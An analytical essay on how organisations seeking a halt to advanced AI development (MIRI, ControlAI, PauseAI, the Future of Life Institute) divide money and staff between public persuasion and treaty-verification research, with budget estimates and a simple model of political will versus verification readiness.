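The communications team grew the most. MIRI had advertised in December for two to eight people within three months, most on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000. MIRI (2026) reported in its 19 March newsletter that the team had grown "from 5 people to 13".

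The newsletter's starting figure of five is consistent with the fundraising appeal's figure of roughly seven full-time employees, because the appeal included Soares and Yudkowsky, whom the staff page lists under leadership. If the newsletter also leaves them out of its later figure of thirteen, MIRI made eight hires, the most it had asked for. The spring staff page lists only ten communications staff. Some of the other three may have been contractors, or MIRI may not have listed everyone.

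At the advertised salaries, eight people would cost $0.64M to $1.28M a year before benefits and taxes. MIRI's projection for 2026 included $0.6M to $1M for new staff across the organisation. The communications hires alone may have used most or all of that by March, so outreach's share of 2026 spending will probably be higher than the projected 58%. For example, the share would rise to 65% if outreach cost $1M more than planned and research spending matched the plan.

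One of the advertised jobs was for an analyst who would track which messages work and which confuse people. MIRI had admitted in 2024 that it could not easily measure the effect of its articles and interviews, and it was now hiring someone to try to do so.

The governance team also grew, but by fewer people. In its 2 December newsletter, MIRI (2025) welcomed Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, and Robi Rahman, a data scientist who had worked at the research group Epoch. They and Naci Cankaya, who is not on the older team page, brought the team from three researchers to six by spring 2026. The team's founder, Lisa Thiergart, who had argued in 2024 that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, had left by then.

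MIRI looked for more governance researchers through a fellowship. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applicants for an eight-week programme in the spring or summer of 2026, and one of the programme's main goals was to find full-time staff. Fellows would receive $1,200 for each 40-hour week, or $9,600 in total. Stipends for ten fellows would cost less than $100,000, or about as much as one communications employee, though travel and supervisors' time would add to this. Four of the eight suggested projects were about verification, such as how to tell AI training apart from other heavy computing when the operator is trying to hide it. Another concerned steps that might help distrustful countries begin a halt before verification was ready.

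The difference in hiring may partly reflect who was available. Many people can write or run a social media account, but few know both how AI chips work and how governments negotiate treaties. A fellowship is a sensible way to find and train such people, but it is slower than advertising for a writer.

### A news service and an advertising campaign

MIRI had told donors that in 2026 its communications team would produce less new material, do more to help other people use what it already had, and spend more time responding to the news. The news work soon displaced the other two goals. MIRI's mid-year post *Announcing* introduced AI StopWatch, a service on which MIRI's writers and analysts publish news and commentary seven days a week, with daily digests and a podcast. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become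 more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger. The team of five would have struggled to find enough staff time for a daily publication.

The same post reported six new papers by the governance team for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Research had continued alongside the larger outreach effort.

The advertising campaign of November 2026 was a different kind of expense. MIRI made it with the agency Don't Panic, as rcc noted, and the plans for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York meant paying for space as well as the film. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates a company's terms and conditions. It lists terms the public has supposedly accepted, including that AI will very likely kill everyone, and asks visitors to sign a refusal. Another term is that nobody can stop because someone else might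 build superintelligence first. In reply, the site offers a video about a treaty, and its sources include MIRI's plain-language summary of its own verification report. The governance team's work therefore supplied part of the argument for a campaign that belongs to the outreach budget.

MIRI has not published the campaign's cost. In a comment on its 2025 fundraiser, an employee explained that MIRI does not publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget. On 3 December 2026, its latest posts included no new budget or appeal for funds. The previous two years' audits were ready in June and July, so the first full account of how MIRI divided its money in 2026 will probably not appear until mid-2027.

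## How do other groups that want a halt divide their effort?

MIRI is unusual among the groups that want a halt because it employs its own verification researchers. ControlAI and PauseAI put almost all their effort into persuasion. The Future of Life Institute spends about six times as much as MIRI, but more than half of that goes to grants, and its accounts do not list what the grants paid for. The published figures for these groups do not separate persuasion from verification, so any split is partly an estimate.

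### ControlAI

ControlAI wants an international ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). After its founding in October 2023 it ran three campaigns in quick succession, one of them against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of human extinction. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain this narrow focus. They expect a ban to require such large sacrifices from governments that officials will look for half-measures, and they think only people who understand that superintelligence could kill everyone will resist the pressure to settle for these. They think a general dislike of AI would not be enough and might do harm.

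In 2025 and early 2026 ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three of them briefed British parliamentarians, and little more than one worked on the US Congress. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, added in March 2026, in a post about the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, that one person covered Canada and another covered Germany. Briefing lawmakers therefore occupied about six people, or 40% to 70% of the staff. (lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. This is more of a problem for their praise of the campaign than for a head count.)

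The rest of the staff run the organisation, draft policy and try to reach the public. They brief journalists and online video creators, and maintain a website that helps people write to their representatives. By the time ControlAI published its plan, about 30,000 people had used it to send more than 200,000 messages. Miotti put the number of lawmakers briefed at 279 in March 2026, and ControlAI now puts it at more than 400 on its website.

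ControlAI's plan does not state its current budget, but $1M to $5M a year seems a reasonable estimate. Its 9 to 15 employees would cost $0.9M to $3M a year at $100,000 to $200,000 each. It also pays for advertising. ControlAI says people in the United States have seen its material about 200 million times. Buying all of those views would cost $1.8M at the average YouTube price it quotes, $9 per thousand, but some were free. In the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the same plan as posted to the forum LessWrong, one of ControlAI's staff wrote that the organisation could grow about a hundredfold. If he meant growth to the $500M a year that the plan also discusses, the present budget is about $5M.

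Unlike MIRI, ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit in the United States, so it can lobby without the spending limits that apply to charities, but its donors get no tax deduction. It has mostly lobbied ordinary members of legislatures. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry from October 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This is a large gap because ministers and their officials would negotiate a treaty. Miotti and colleagues say they will put more effort into reaching the executive branch.

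### What ControlAI would do with $50 million a year

Miotti and colleagues also describe how they would spend a budget perhaps ten or more times the present one:

- $16M for advertisements, with about six people to run them
- about 18 advocates to brief the US Congress and six more for state legislatures
- a British operation more than three times its present size, and one as large as today's in every other G7 country and at the European Union
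- staff to train local volunteer leaders and help pay for their events
- one team to approach journalists, academics, religious leaders and other people whom the public trusts
- policy researchers, with help from parliamentary lawyers, to draft bills and treaty proposals

Advertising may take an even larger share than it first appears. ControlAI assumes that 60% of its advertising money would go to the United States, and its estimate of about two billion American views is correct only if the whole $16M is spent there. If that $16M is only the American 60%, worldwide advertising would cost about $27M, more than half of the budget.

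The plan for Congress is also ambitious. To meet all 535 members within three to six months, each of the 18 advocates would have to meet five to ten members a month. ControlAI's first US staff met 18 members in five months, or fewer than four a month. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that the advocates might spend much of their time with congressional aides instead.

None of this money is for verification research. The policy researchers come closest, but their job would be to define superintelligence in law and show politicians that a workable treaty is possible. ControlAI says that with $500M a year it would also fund other organisations, and mentions candid communicators and groups working on international coordination.

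Miotti and colleagues put the chance of achieving a ban at about 10% with $50M a year and 30% with $500M. The six hurdles they considered include keeping a healthy internal culture during rapid growth, making superintelligence one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States, and getting the major powers to enforce a ban. They don't list detecting violations as a separate hurdle, which suggests that ControlAI does not see verification as one of the main risks to its plan.

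The two estimates also imply that persuasion has diminishing returns. Each million dollars adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a ban for the first $50 million, and about 0.04 points for the next $450 million. A donor with $500 million who accepted these figures might reasonably ask whether some of the later money would do more good funding laboratory tests of ways to monitor chips. But the figures are too weak to support much of a calculation. ControlAI describes them as mostly gut feeling, and one LessWrong commenter saw no reason given for 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. One of the plan's authors replied that two of them had guessed separately and come up with similar numbers. Colleagues who share a view of politics are likely to make similar mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

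### Why ControlAI thinks awareness is the bottleneck

ControlAI's staff had met lawmakers more than 300 times when they wrote the plan, and most of the lawmakers had never heard anyone explain the extinction risk before. Miotti and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of basic awareness. They argue that the officials who negotiate treaties rarely take a bold position on their own and respond to colleagues, family, the news, legislators and voters, so the warning has to reach them from many of these sources at once.

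One LessWrong commenter objected that awareness can make the danger worse. The commenter argued that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the risks and responded by starting AI companies, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become might race to use it for military and social control. ControlAI's side replied that an entrepreneur who hears about AI will start a company because that is what entrepreneurs do, whereas a democratic government spreads its decisions across many people, which favours caution. It also argued that a ban is impossible without mass awareness, so there is no point in weighing the possible side effects of creating it.

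The second answer shows at most that awareness is necessary. A ban also needs some way to catch cheats, and the same reasoning would justify spending on that. To show that awareness is the binding constraint, ControlAI must also argue that verification is already good enough or that others will provide it. There is also some evidence that awareness among lawmakers is not enough. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister to back a ban in September 2026, and the government declined.

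Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that governments could monitor a ban because advanced AI depends on a large and traceable industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the American firm Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines needed to make them. AI data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. He thinks the missing pieces are recognition of the threat and the political will to act on it. Miotti called for a ban again in TIME that September.

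Miotti's examples cover the easier part of verification, finding the chips and buildings. A satellite image does not show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a permitted one, and anyone enforcing a halt that leaves existing products in use would have to tell the two apart. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He treats this as a reason to persuade governments quickly, but it is equally a reason to begin verification research now, because better methods might keep a ban enforceable for longer.

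ControlAI does some work on the off switch. It helped the British MP Alex Sobel draft an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel and others proposed it in March 2026. This work is policy design, and the amendment would give Britain a legal power without giving other countries a way to check how it was used.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

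PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations with different leaders. PauseAI is an international federation of volunteer groups. It wants a binding treaty to stop the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. PauseAI US wants people to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence while doing so is dangerous. Its main activities are protests and lobbying.

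Both have very little money. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 over about three years from 2023, or around $200,000 a year, while working in more than 15 countries. Its spending has probably risen since the early days. Joseph Miller, who organises the British branch, says that branch alone costs about £100,000 a year. The international organisation covered those costs until mid-2026, when the branch had to start raising its own money. PauseAI itself expected to run out of money in October 2026.

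Some of PauseAI's support does not appear as spending. It lists more than 100 volunteers and a Google grant of $10,000 a month in free advertising, which would be worth $120,000 over a year. If each volunteer gave five hours a week, their work would equal that of about 12 full-time employees. PauseAI has given volunteers more than €40,000 in small grants for their own projects and written guides to organising protests, handing out leaflets and lobbying.

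Within about a year, PauseAI's British branch held two conferences in Britain, arranged another in the European Parliament and gathered the signatures of 63 politicians for an open letter, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. It also helped organise what it calls the largest AI protest in the world. That record is modest, since PauseAI counted 300 people at its largest protest in London.

PauseAI US raised $100,000 and said this would cover more than a third of its costs for 2025, which implies a budget of less than $300,000. On its donation page, it reports that it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails.

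ControlAI emphasises that too few people know about the danger. PauseAI agrees, but thinks politicians who know may still lack the political will to act. Its leaders give the hypothetical example of a member of the European Parliament who is convinced by an excellent briefing from a ControlAI expert but then turns to other issues, because no voter has written to her about AI and the industry would fight her if she acted. They say something similar happened at their Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore tries to build an organised group of voters whom politicians can count.

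PauseAI US suggests a different obstacle, which is that officials wrongly believe cooperation is impossible. On another of its donation pages, it says that its protests and lobbying are meant to show officials that they can cooperate not to build artificial general intelligence, because "the will and the ways are there". A crowd of supporters may help show that the will exists, but it cannot show that there is a workable way to cooperate. For that, officials would want evidence that inspectors can catch violations.

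PauseAI US also belongs to a coalition for a "Baruch Plan for AI", named after a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. That proposal failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union, though both said they wanted international control, could not agree about inspections and vetoes.

PauseAI has a clear position on who should do the verification work. It thinks a pause has five conditions:

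1. visible public support that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding
2. agreement among experts and other influential people that a pause is the responsible choice
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
5. an ability to turn a sudden event, such as an AI accident, into political action

PauseAI works on the first, third and fifth conditions, and mostly leaves the other two to experts and policy organisations. It plans research on policy measures, but only to keep its own proposal up to date. It expects the best opportunity to come suddenly, and says a treaty will be achievable only if the technical preparation has gone on in parallel. PauseAI therefore neglects verification because it is betting that others will finish that work in time, not because it considers the work unimportant.

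PauseAI is relying on fewer people than this suggests. It names ControlAI and MIRI as examples of policy organisations that prepare governance proposals, but ControlAI's plan contains no verification research. That leaves MIRI's small governance team and specialists outside the movement to do it. PauseAI also admits that it could divert money from more useful projects, and that this would be hard to detect because nobody can observe what donors would otherwise have funded. Its budget is a few hundred thousand dollars, so it cannot yet have diverted much.

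### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the richest of these organisations and the hardest to classify. Anthony Aguirre, who leads it, has argued against building AI that can replace people. *Chapter 8* of his online essay "Keep the Future Human" (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a way to prevent artificial general intelligence. In October 2025, FLI also organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A person could sign that statement and still expect researchers to solve alignment eventually, so FLI's position does not require MIRI's pessimism.

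FLI spent $46.2M in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's audited accounts.

| | 2025 spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charitable organisations | $26.7M | 58% |
| Marketing and communications | $5.8M | 13% |
| Payroll | $5.0M | 11% |
| Legal and professional fees | $4.4M | 9% |
| Contracts and awards | $2.0M | 4% |
| Travel and events | $1.7M | 4% |
| Everything else | $0.6M | 1% |

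FLI spent one and a half times as much on marketing and communications alone as MIRI spent on its whole outreach programme that year. FLI's total spending on persuasion was higher, because some of its salaries, fees and events must also have supported campaigns. But the total was less than $17.6M, which is all of FLI's programme spending other than grants, because that figure also covers a policy and research department, which publishes an index comparing the safety practices of AI companies. Of four recent projects on its website, FLI classes only the index as policy and research, and the other three, including the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as communications.

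The grants are the main uncertainty. FLI also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, so some of the $26.7M may not concern AI, and the grants that do may pay for campaigns, alignment research or verification. FLI has shown an interest in verification by working with Mithril Security, a secure-computing company, on ways to use hardware features to oversee AI, but its accounts don't show how much it now spends on such work. If 1% of its grants went to verification, that would be about $270,000, while 10% would be $2.7M, well above MIRI's entire research spending for the year. A few large FLI grants could therefore change the balance between persuasion and verification more than anything MIRI does with its own staff.

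FLI also avoids some of the pressures that shape other groups' budgets. A single donor provided 99% of its income in 2025, and $45.2M came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI did no fundraising that year. Its leaders need to satisfy very few people besides themselves, while MIRI has to explain its choices to several hundred donors and ControlAI has to convince wealthy people that its plan will work.

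FLI has said less than the campaign groups about what blocks a halt. In speeches at the United Nations in September 2026, several world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls but said that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". This suggests he sees a gap between what leaders say and what they have arranged to do. Verification could be one of those practical solutions, but so could a national law or a limit on compute. A short reaction to the news is also weak evidence of FLI's priorities.

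### The verification specialists

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and RAND have produced much of the detailed research on how to verify AI agreements. As institutions, they are not pessimistic about alignment and do not campaign for a halt. A government might want their research for a narrower agreement, such as a limit on military uses of AI or a shared safety standard for large models. Even someone who expected alignment to succeed could want to know whether a rival was keeping such an agreement.

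The cost of this research is hard to establish. RAND spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, nearly all on other subjects such as defence and health. Counting report authors does not help much either, because some, such as MIRI's Aaron Scher, work elsewhere. Any figure for the specialists is a guess about how many people work on the subject full-time.

Campaign groups can use verification research that other organisations publish. Once RAND has published a method for checking what a group of chips is doing, ControlAI can describe it to a minister without paying for the research. If ControlAI spent $200,000 on a verification researcher, it might add one person to a field where universities and research institutes already employ better-qualified people. The same money would pay for another advocate in Washington to ask members of Congress to ban superintelligence, which RAND will not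 do. Officials may also put more trust in a verification study from an institution that has no campaign to promote. Each group does work that the others would not, so ControlAI can spend little on verification and still believe that it matters a great deal.

This arrangement could still leave gaps. Specialists choose questions that suit their own funders and governments, and a method good enough for a modest agreement between cautious partners might be useless for a halt. A halt might have to last for decades and withstand a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Once the reports are written, somebody also has to build devices, test them against people trying to defeat them, and persuade rival governments to accept them in their data centres. It is less obvious that a university or think tank will pay for all of that.

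### The balance across the field

A rough total assumes that the specialist bodies together employ 10 to 40 full-time-equivalent researchers on verification, at $150,000 to $250,000 each, and that FLI gives between nothing and 10% of its grants to verification. MIRI's outreach costs and the estimate of its verification spending come from its accounts and its plans for 2026. The spending figures are in millions of dollars a year and exclude general administration where possible.

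| | Persuasion | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3.2 to 3.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| ControlAI | 1 to 5 | Close to 0 |
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | 0.4 to 0.7 | Close to 0 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.8 to 17.6 | 0 to 2.7 |
| Specialist bodies | Close to 0 | 1.5 to 10 |
| Total | 10 to 27 | 2 to 14 |

Near the middle of these ranges, persuasion gets a little more than twice as much money as verification. At the extremes, verification could get somewhat more than persuasion, or less than a tenth as much. Most of this uncertainty comes from FLI and the specialists. MIRI, ControlAI and the two PauseAI organisations could all double their spending on verification without changing the overall split much.

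The result is clearer for the organisations that want a halt. Excluding the specialists, they put at most about $3.6M into verification and at least $10M into persuasion. Even on the lowest estimate for persuasion, FLI would have to give more than a third of its grants to verification to make the two equal. That is possible, but it would be surprising because FLI's public projects are mostly about communications.

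Persuasion and verification are probably closer in staff numbers than in spending. MIRI had 13 people in communications by March 2026, ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees, and the two PauseAI organisations might have 5 to 10 between them. FLI's payroll would cover around 30 people at typical salaries, of whom perhaps 10 to 25 work on persuasion. That makes about 35 to 65 paid staff on persuasion, not counting volunteers, compared with 12 to 45 people on verification under the same assumptions as before. The gap in spending is wider because, as at MIRI, campaigns pay for much more than staff. Hardware testing could narrow that gap, since it requires chips and laboratories.

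These totals cover 2025 and early 2026 and could soon be out of date. The gifts MIRI received in early 2026 were large by the standards of every campaign group here except FLI. If a donor gave ControlAI the $50M a year it wants, funding for persuasion would rise to several times its present level without any increase for verification.

| Group | Approximate split | Stated obstacle to a halt | Source |
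|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Nearly all persuasion, with some drafting of laws and treaties; budget estimated from staff numbers | Politicians and the public do not know about the extinction risk | Miotti and colleagues; lgonza |
| PauseAI | Nearly all persuasion, much of it by volunteers | Politicians who agree have no organised voters behind them | PauseAI |
| PauseAI US | Nearly all persuasion | Officials do not see that cooperation is possible | PauseAI US |
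| Future of Life Institute | $5.8M to $17.6M on persuasion; no figure for verification within $26.7M of grants | Leaders call for restraint but lack practical solutions | FLI's accounts; Aguirre |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and RAND | Research, with no campaign for a halt; no figure for verification spending | None, because neither is seeking a halt | Harack and colleagues; Baker and colleagues |

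## What can a division of effort reveal about an organisation's beliefs?

The organisations that want a halt spend far more on persuasion than on verification, but this doesn't establish that they think lack of political will is the main obstacle. That conclusion relies on the unsafe assumptions that a group's budget shows what it thinks is the best use of its next dollar, and that the best use of a dollar is always to work on whatever is scarcest.

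### Scarcity and value for money

A simple model, invented for illustration and not used by any of these organisations, shows why the scarcest thing may not be the best buy. Let *W* be the chance that governments have enough political will for a halt. Let *V* be the chance that, if they do, a form of verification they can accept is ready. The chance of a halt is then

P = W × V

The model leaves out other things a halt needs, such as agreement on its terms, and assumes that work on one number does not change the other.

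*P* is the product of *W* and *V*, so a 10% rise in either raises *P* by 10%. An organisation has divided its money well when one more dollar would raise *W* or *V* by the same proportion. If the dollar would raise *W* by a larger proportion, the organisation should move money into persuasion until the proportions are equal.

Suppose *W* is 0.05 and *V* is 0.60, so a halt has a 3% chance. The table shows what another $1M might achieve.

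| Use of the next $1M | W | V | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not spent | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.0300 |
| Persuasion, if it works well | 0.055 | 0.60 | 0.0330 |
| Verification | 0.050 | 0.66 | 0.0330 |
| Persuasion, if it works less well | 0.052 | 0.60 | 0.0312 |

If persuasion works well, money spent on it raises the chance of a halt as much as the same amount spent on verification. The organisation might then reasonably split its money evenly, even though it thinks the will to halt is twelve times scarcer than verification. If persuasion works less well, spending on verification adds two and a half times as much to the chance of a halt as spending on persuasion, even though will is just as scarce as before.

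Will (*W*) is still the binding constraint in both cases, because raising it by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to *P*, while raising verification (*V*) by one point adds only 0.05. But when persuasion works less well, a point of will costs $5M and a point of verification about $170,000. A point of will then adds twelve times as much to *P* but costs about thirty times as much, so money spent on verification raises *P* more.

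A similar result holds for whole budgets. Suppose *W* grows in proportion to *x*ᵃ, where *x* is spending on persuasion, and *V* in proportion to *y*ᵇ, where *y* is spending on verification. If *a* and *b* are between 0 and 1, both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. Another dollar raises *W* by the proportion *a*/*x* or *V* by the proportion *b*/*y*. The best split makes these proportions equal, so *x*/*y* = *a*/*b*.

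The levels of *W* and *V* do not appear in this result. An organisation that follows the rule and spends five times as much on persuasion must think that *W* responds five times as strongly to money as *V* does. It could think this whether it puts *W* at 5% and *V* at 60% or the other way round. A budget is therefore much better evidence of how strongly an organisation thinks each condition responds to money than of which condition it thinks is further from being met.

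### When verification money would buy nothing

The inference from spending to scarcity works much better if a halt faces a strict bottleneck, like the restaurant that has plenty of tables and too few stoves. The formula is then

P = min(W, V)

which means that *P* equals whichever number is smaller. (*V* here is the overall chance that verification is ready, whether or not governments want a halt.) With *W* at 0.05 and *V* at 0.60, *P* is 0.05. Raising *V* to 0.66 leaves *P* at 0.05, while raising *W* to 0.055 raises *P* to 0.055. Money spent on verification buys nothing until *W* has climbed all the way to 0.60.

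The two formulas reflect different beliefs about what would happen once governments wanted a halt. Under the product, with *V* at 0.60, governments would find no acceptable way to check each other in 40% of cases. Under the strict bottleneck, they would always find one, perhaps because determined governments could pay for a crash research programme or let in inspectors they would refuse today.

*The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports its claim by pointing to solutions that nobody is using. It argues that even cheap and obvious regulation moves very slowly. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would together remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies will have the time or appetite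 to carry out. If he is right, finding more measures would not help much. But the post is about AI safety practices in general, and its argument applies to verification only if usable methods of checking a halt already exist and governments have yet to adopt them.

robo (2024), in *robo's Shortform*, agreed that people worried about AI had neglected politics but drew a different lesson. They had been unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation, and robo thought they were about to repeat the mistake. Suppose 40% of people came to believe that AI could really take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population was losing its job every month. robo asked whether anyone had a plan for that moment, and found almost no posts on the forum LessWrong about what governments could do with such support.

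Public agreement is not the same as *W*, but a sudden change in opinion could raise *W* a great deal. If *W* rose from 0.05 to 0.40, the same six-point improvement in *V* would add 2.4 points to the chance of a halt instead of 0.3. An organisation that expects such a jump and thinks verification takes a long time to prepare might therefore invest in verification now.

### Other reasons to spend on persuasion

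An organisation may also favour persuasion for reasons that have little to do with what it thinks is blocking a halt. US limits on lobbying by charities, however, mostly discourage persuasion. Under the expenditure test that many charities choose, one of MIRI's size could spend a little over $500,000 a year on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to lobby. Books and advertisements that warn about a danger generally do not count as lobbying unless they take a side on particular legislation. The rules therefore give MIRI a reason to prefer public education and research to lobbying, but no reason to spend more on public education than on research. Without them, it might spend even more on persuasion. The rules do not apply to ControlAI, so they cannot explain its choices.

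An organisation's existing skills explain more of how it divides its effort. PauseAI's main resource is its volunteers, who can hand out leaflets or visit a politician but mostly could not test a monitoring device, so asking them to protest takes very little away from verification research. Google also gives PauseAI free advertising, which cannot fund anything else. MIRI, by contrast, did mainly technical research for most of its history and then moved money away from it. A change that goes against an organisation's habits is better evidence of its beliefs than a decision to carry on as before. Even so, skills may partly explain MIRI's change too, because people who are good at the theory of alignment may know little about chips or inspections, and Yudkowsky and Soares were already experienced writers.

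Campaigns can also absorb money faster than research can. Miotti and colleagues contrast ControlAI's "industrial" approach with work that depends on exceptional people and is hard to repeat, such as writing a successful book. They say that even a new graduate can take one of ControlAI's numerical targets and "make it go up". ControlAI's one employee in Canada had no previous policy experience and briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Verification researchers are harder to find. Suppose an organisation receives $10M and thinks verification is the better buy, but can recruit only three suitable researchers at $250,000 each. If it puts the rest into advertising, it will spend about twelve times as much on persuasion as on verification.

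A shortage of recruits may not fully explain why an organisation does little verification research, since people who can do persuasion well can also be hard to find. The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* identifies staffing as the main constraint on MIRI's communications, because few candidates combined excellent writing, a habit of using only valid arguments and agreement with MIRI's outlook. An organisation can also pay for research without hiring anyone, by funding a university laboratory, buying chips for tests or offering a prize. If it has money to spare and does none of these things, a shortage of recruits is a weak explanation.

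ControlAI's preference for results it can count may affect how it divides its effort as much as its supply of staff does. It deliberately chooses measurable intermediate goals, such as the number of lawmakers who support its campaign. It also counts public statements about extinction risk by lawmakers it has briefed, and had counted 21 in Britain when it published its plan. Progress on verification is harder to count, because a method that looks promising for two years may turn out to have a fatal flaw. A group that manages itself by countable targets will tend to choose persuasion even if it is unsure what is blocking a halt.

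The targets do not measure *W* either. ControlAI got 125 British politicians to sign its statement within sixteen months, and lgonza judges that funding more of its work with lawmakers would probably be among the most cost-effective uses of additional money. This is at least a judgement about marginal effort, which the model requires. But nobody knows how much another signature from an ordinary member of Parliament changes the chance that a government will accept a halt.

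### Donors, other groups and research that persuades

Donors' preferences, which may differ from an organisation's own, probably do not explain MIRI's turn towards outreach in 2025, because MIRI paid for most of that year's work from savings. It attributes those savings to support it received in 2020 and 2021, when it was still mainly an alignment research organisation. In December 2025 it told donors that it did not know how many past funders would also support its communications and governance work. Many did, and MIRI later reported that returning donors had given 62% of the money from individuals. Its announcement of the $10M and $2.9M gifts that followed mentions no conditions on their use.

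Donors can influence an organisation without setting conditions, since a bestselling book is easier to show them than a study of the connections between chips. The problem is greater for ControlAI, which calls awareness the bottleneck in the same document in which it requests $50M a year, mostly to raise awareness. ControlAI would be a poor candidate for that money if it thought verification was the obstacle, so its stated belief and its planned budget are not two independent pieces of evidence.

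When a group relies on other groups' work, its budget can look more lopsided than its beliefs. Suppose a group with $5M thinks that *W* and *V* respond equally strongly to money. Other organisations already spend $4M on persuasion and $10M on verification. The combined $19M would be best split evenly, with $9.5M for each, so the group should put its whole $5M into persuasion. Someone who saw only its accounts might think it had no interest in verification.

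Near the middle of the estimates, the field seems to spend roughly twice as much on persuasion as on verification. A group that thought the two responded equally to money would then put its next dollar into verification. So relying on others to do verification cannot fully explain why ControlAI and PauseAI keep adding to persuasion, unless the specialist institutes' spending is near the top of the plausible range. The two groups must also think that persuasion responds more than twice as strongly to money, or that they are much better at it, or they may never have added up what everyone spends.

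Some work counts as research in an organisation's accounts but also persuades. MIRI wrote in its mid-year post that it published its sample treaty "with the intent of demonstrating that it's possible" to enact a global halt. An official who has dismissed a halt as a fantasy may reconsider after reading the treaty's articles. Joe Rogero of MIRI has also written a memo on promising signals from China, and MIRI updated its collection of Chinese statements on AI governance in October 2026. Such a memo can help treaty negotiators and also weaken the objection that China would never agree.

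Work that serves both verification research and public persuasion can be better value than work that serves only one of them well. In the example, if $1M spent on a treaty draft raised *W* and *V* by 6% each, *P* would rise to 0.0337, slightly more than the 0.0330 from raising either number alone by 10%. An accountant could reasonably record the draft as research or outreach, and the choice would change MIRI's apparent priorities without changing its work.

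### What MIRI says and what it pays for

MIRI's statements about the obstacle to a halt do not all agree. Gretta Duleba wrote in the 2024 communications strategy that policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood the danger. Taken literally, this means that understanding is enough and verification is never an obstacle, which is the strict bottleneck claim. MIRI similarly says on its page about its history and aims that its priority is to inform the world about the situation and "what needs to be done".

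Its governance researchers write as if political will is not enough. Barnett and Scher call for urgent action to "build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities" and to prepare for international agreements. Part of the difference is that Duleba was writing about national laws, which a government can enforce without checking on a rival. People on different teams may also hold different views. A budget is often a compromise between colleagues who disagree, so it may not match what any one of them believes.

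MIRI's December 2025 appeal to donors does the most to reconcile the two positions. In it, MIRI said it planned to work out which steps governments could take "assuming different levels of political will", including which laws they should pass next if they wanted to monitor chips. It hoped to give sympathetic politicians complete proposals that they could act on immediately. An organisation might plan this way if it thought political will was scarce but could increase quickly, and wanted to have a response designed before that happened.

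MIRI planned to spend perhaps 3.5 to 6.5 times as much on outreach as on verification in 2026. If it were following the budget rule, it would have to think that *W* responds to money that many times as strongly as *V*. That reading is probably too precise, because MIRI does not claim to follow the rule and made the plan when it was short of money. Its 2025 spending is even harder to interpret, because MIRI organised its communications team that year around the "singular goal" of a successful book launch.

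MIRI's decisions in 2026 are better evidence, because they show where it chose to add effort and it had much more money by then. It hired as many communications staff as it had advertised for, started a daily news service and launched an advertising campaign, while its governance team grew by less. MIRI evidently thought more persuasion was worth funding. A shortage of verification researchers may explain part of the difference.

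MIRI also thought that circumstances were changing in its favour. In an autumn update, it wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun" and mentioned calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. Suppose these events doubled *W* to 0.10 and $1M of persuasion still added half a percentage point. That half point would now raise *W* by only 5%, while the same money spent on verification would still raise *V* by 10%, so MIRI should shift towards verification. But its advertising campaign that November suggests it also thought people had become easier to persuade. If $1M of persuasion now added a full point, persuasion and verification would again be equally good uses of money.

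We can be fairly confident that MIRI does not act as if political will were a strict bottleneck, because it keeps funding verification research that can do little to persuade anyone. A sample treaty may change an official's mind, but a survey of how a data centre's power use leaks information is unlikely to win over a voter. MIRI would have little reason to fund such a survey if it thought willing governments would always find a way to check each other.

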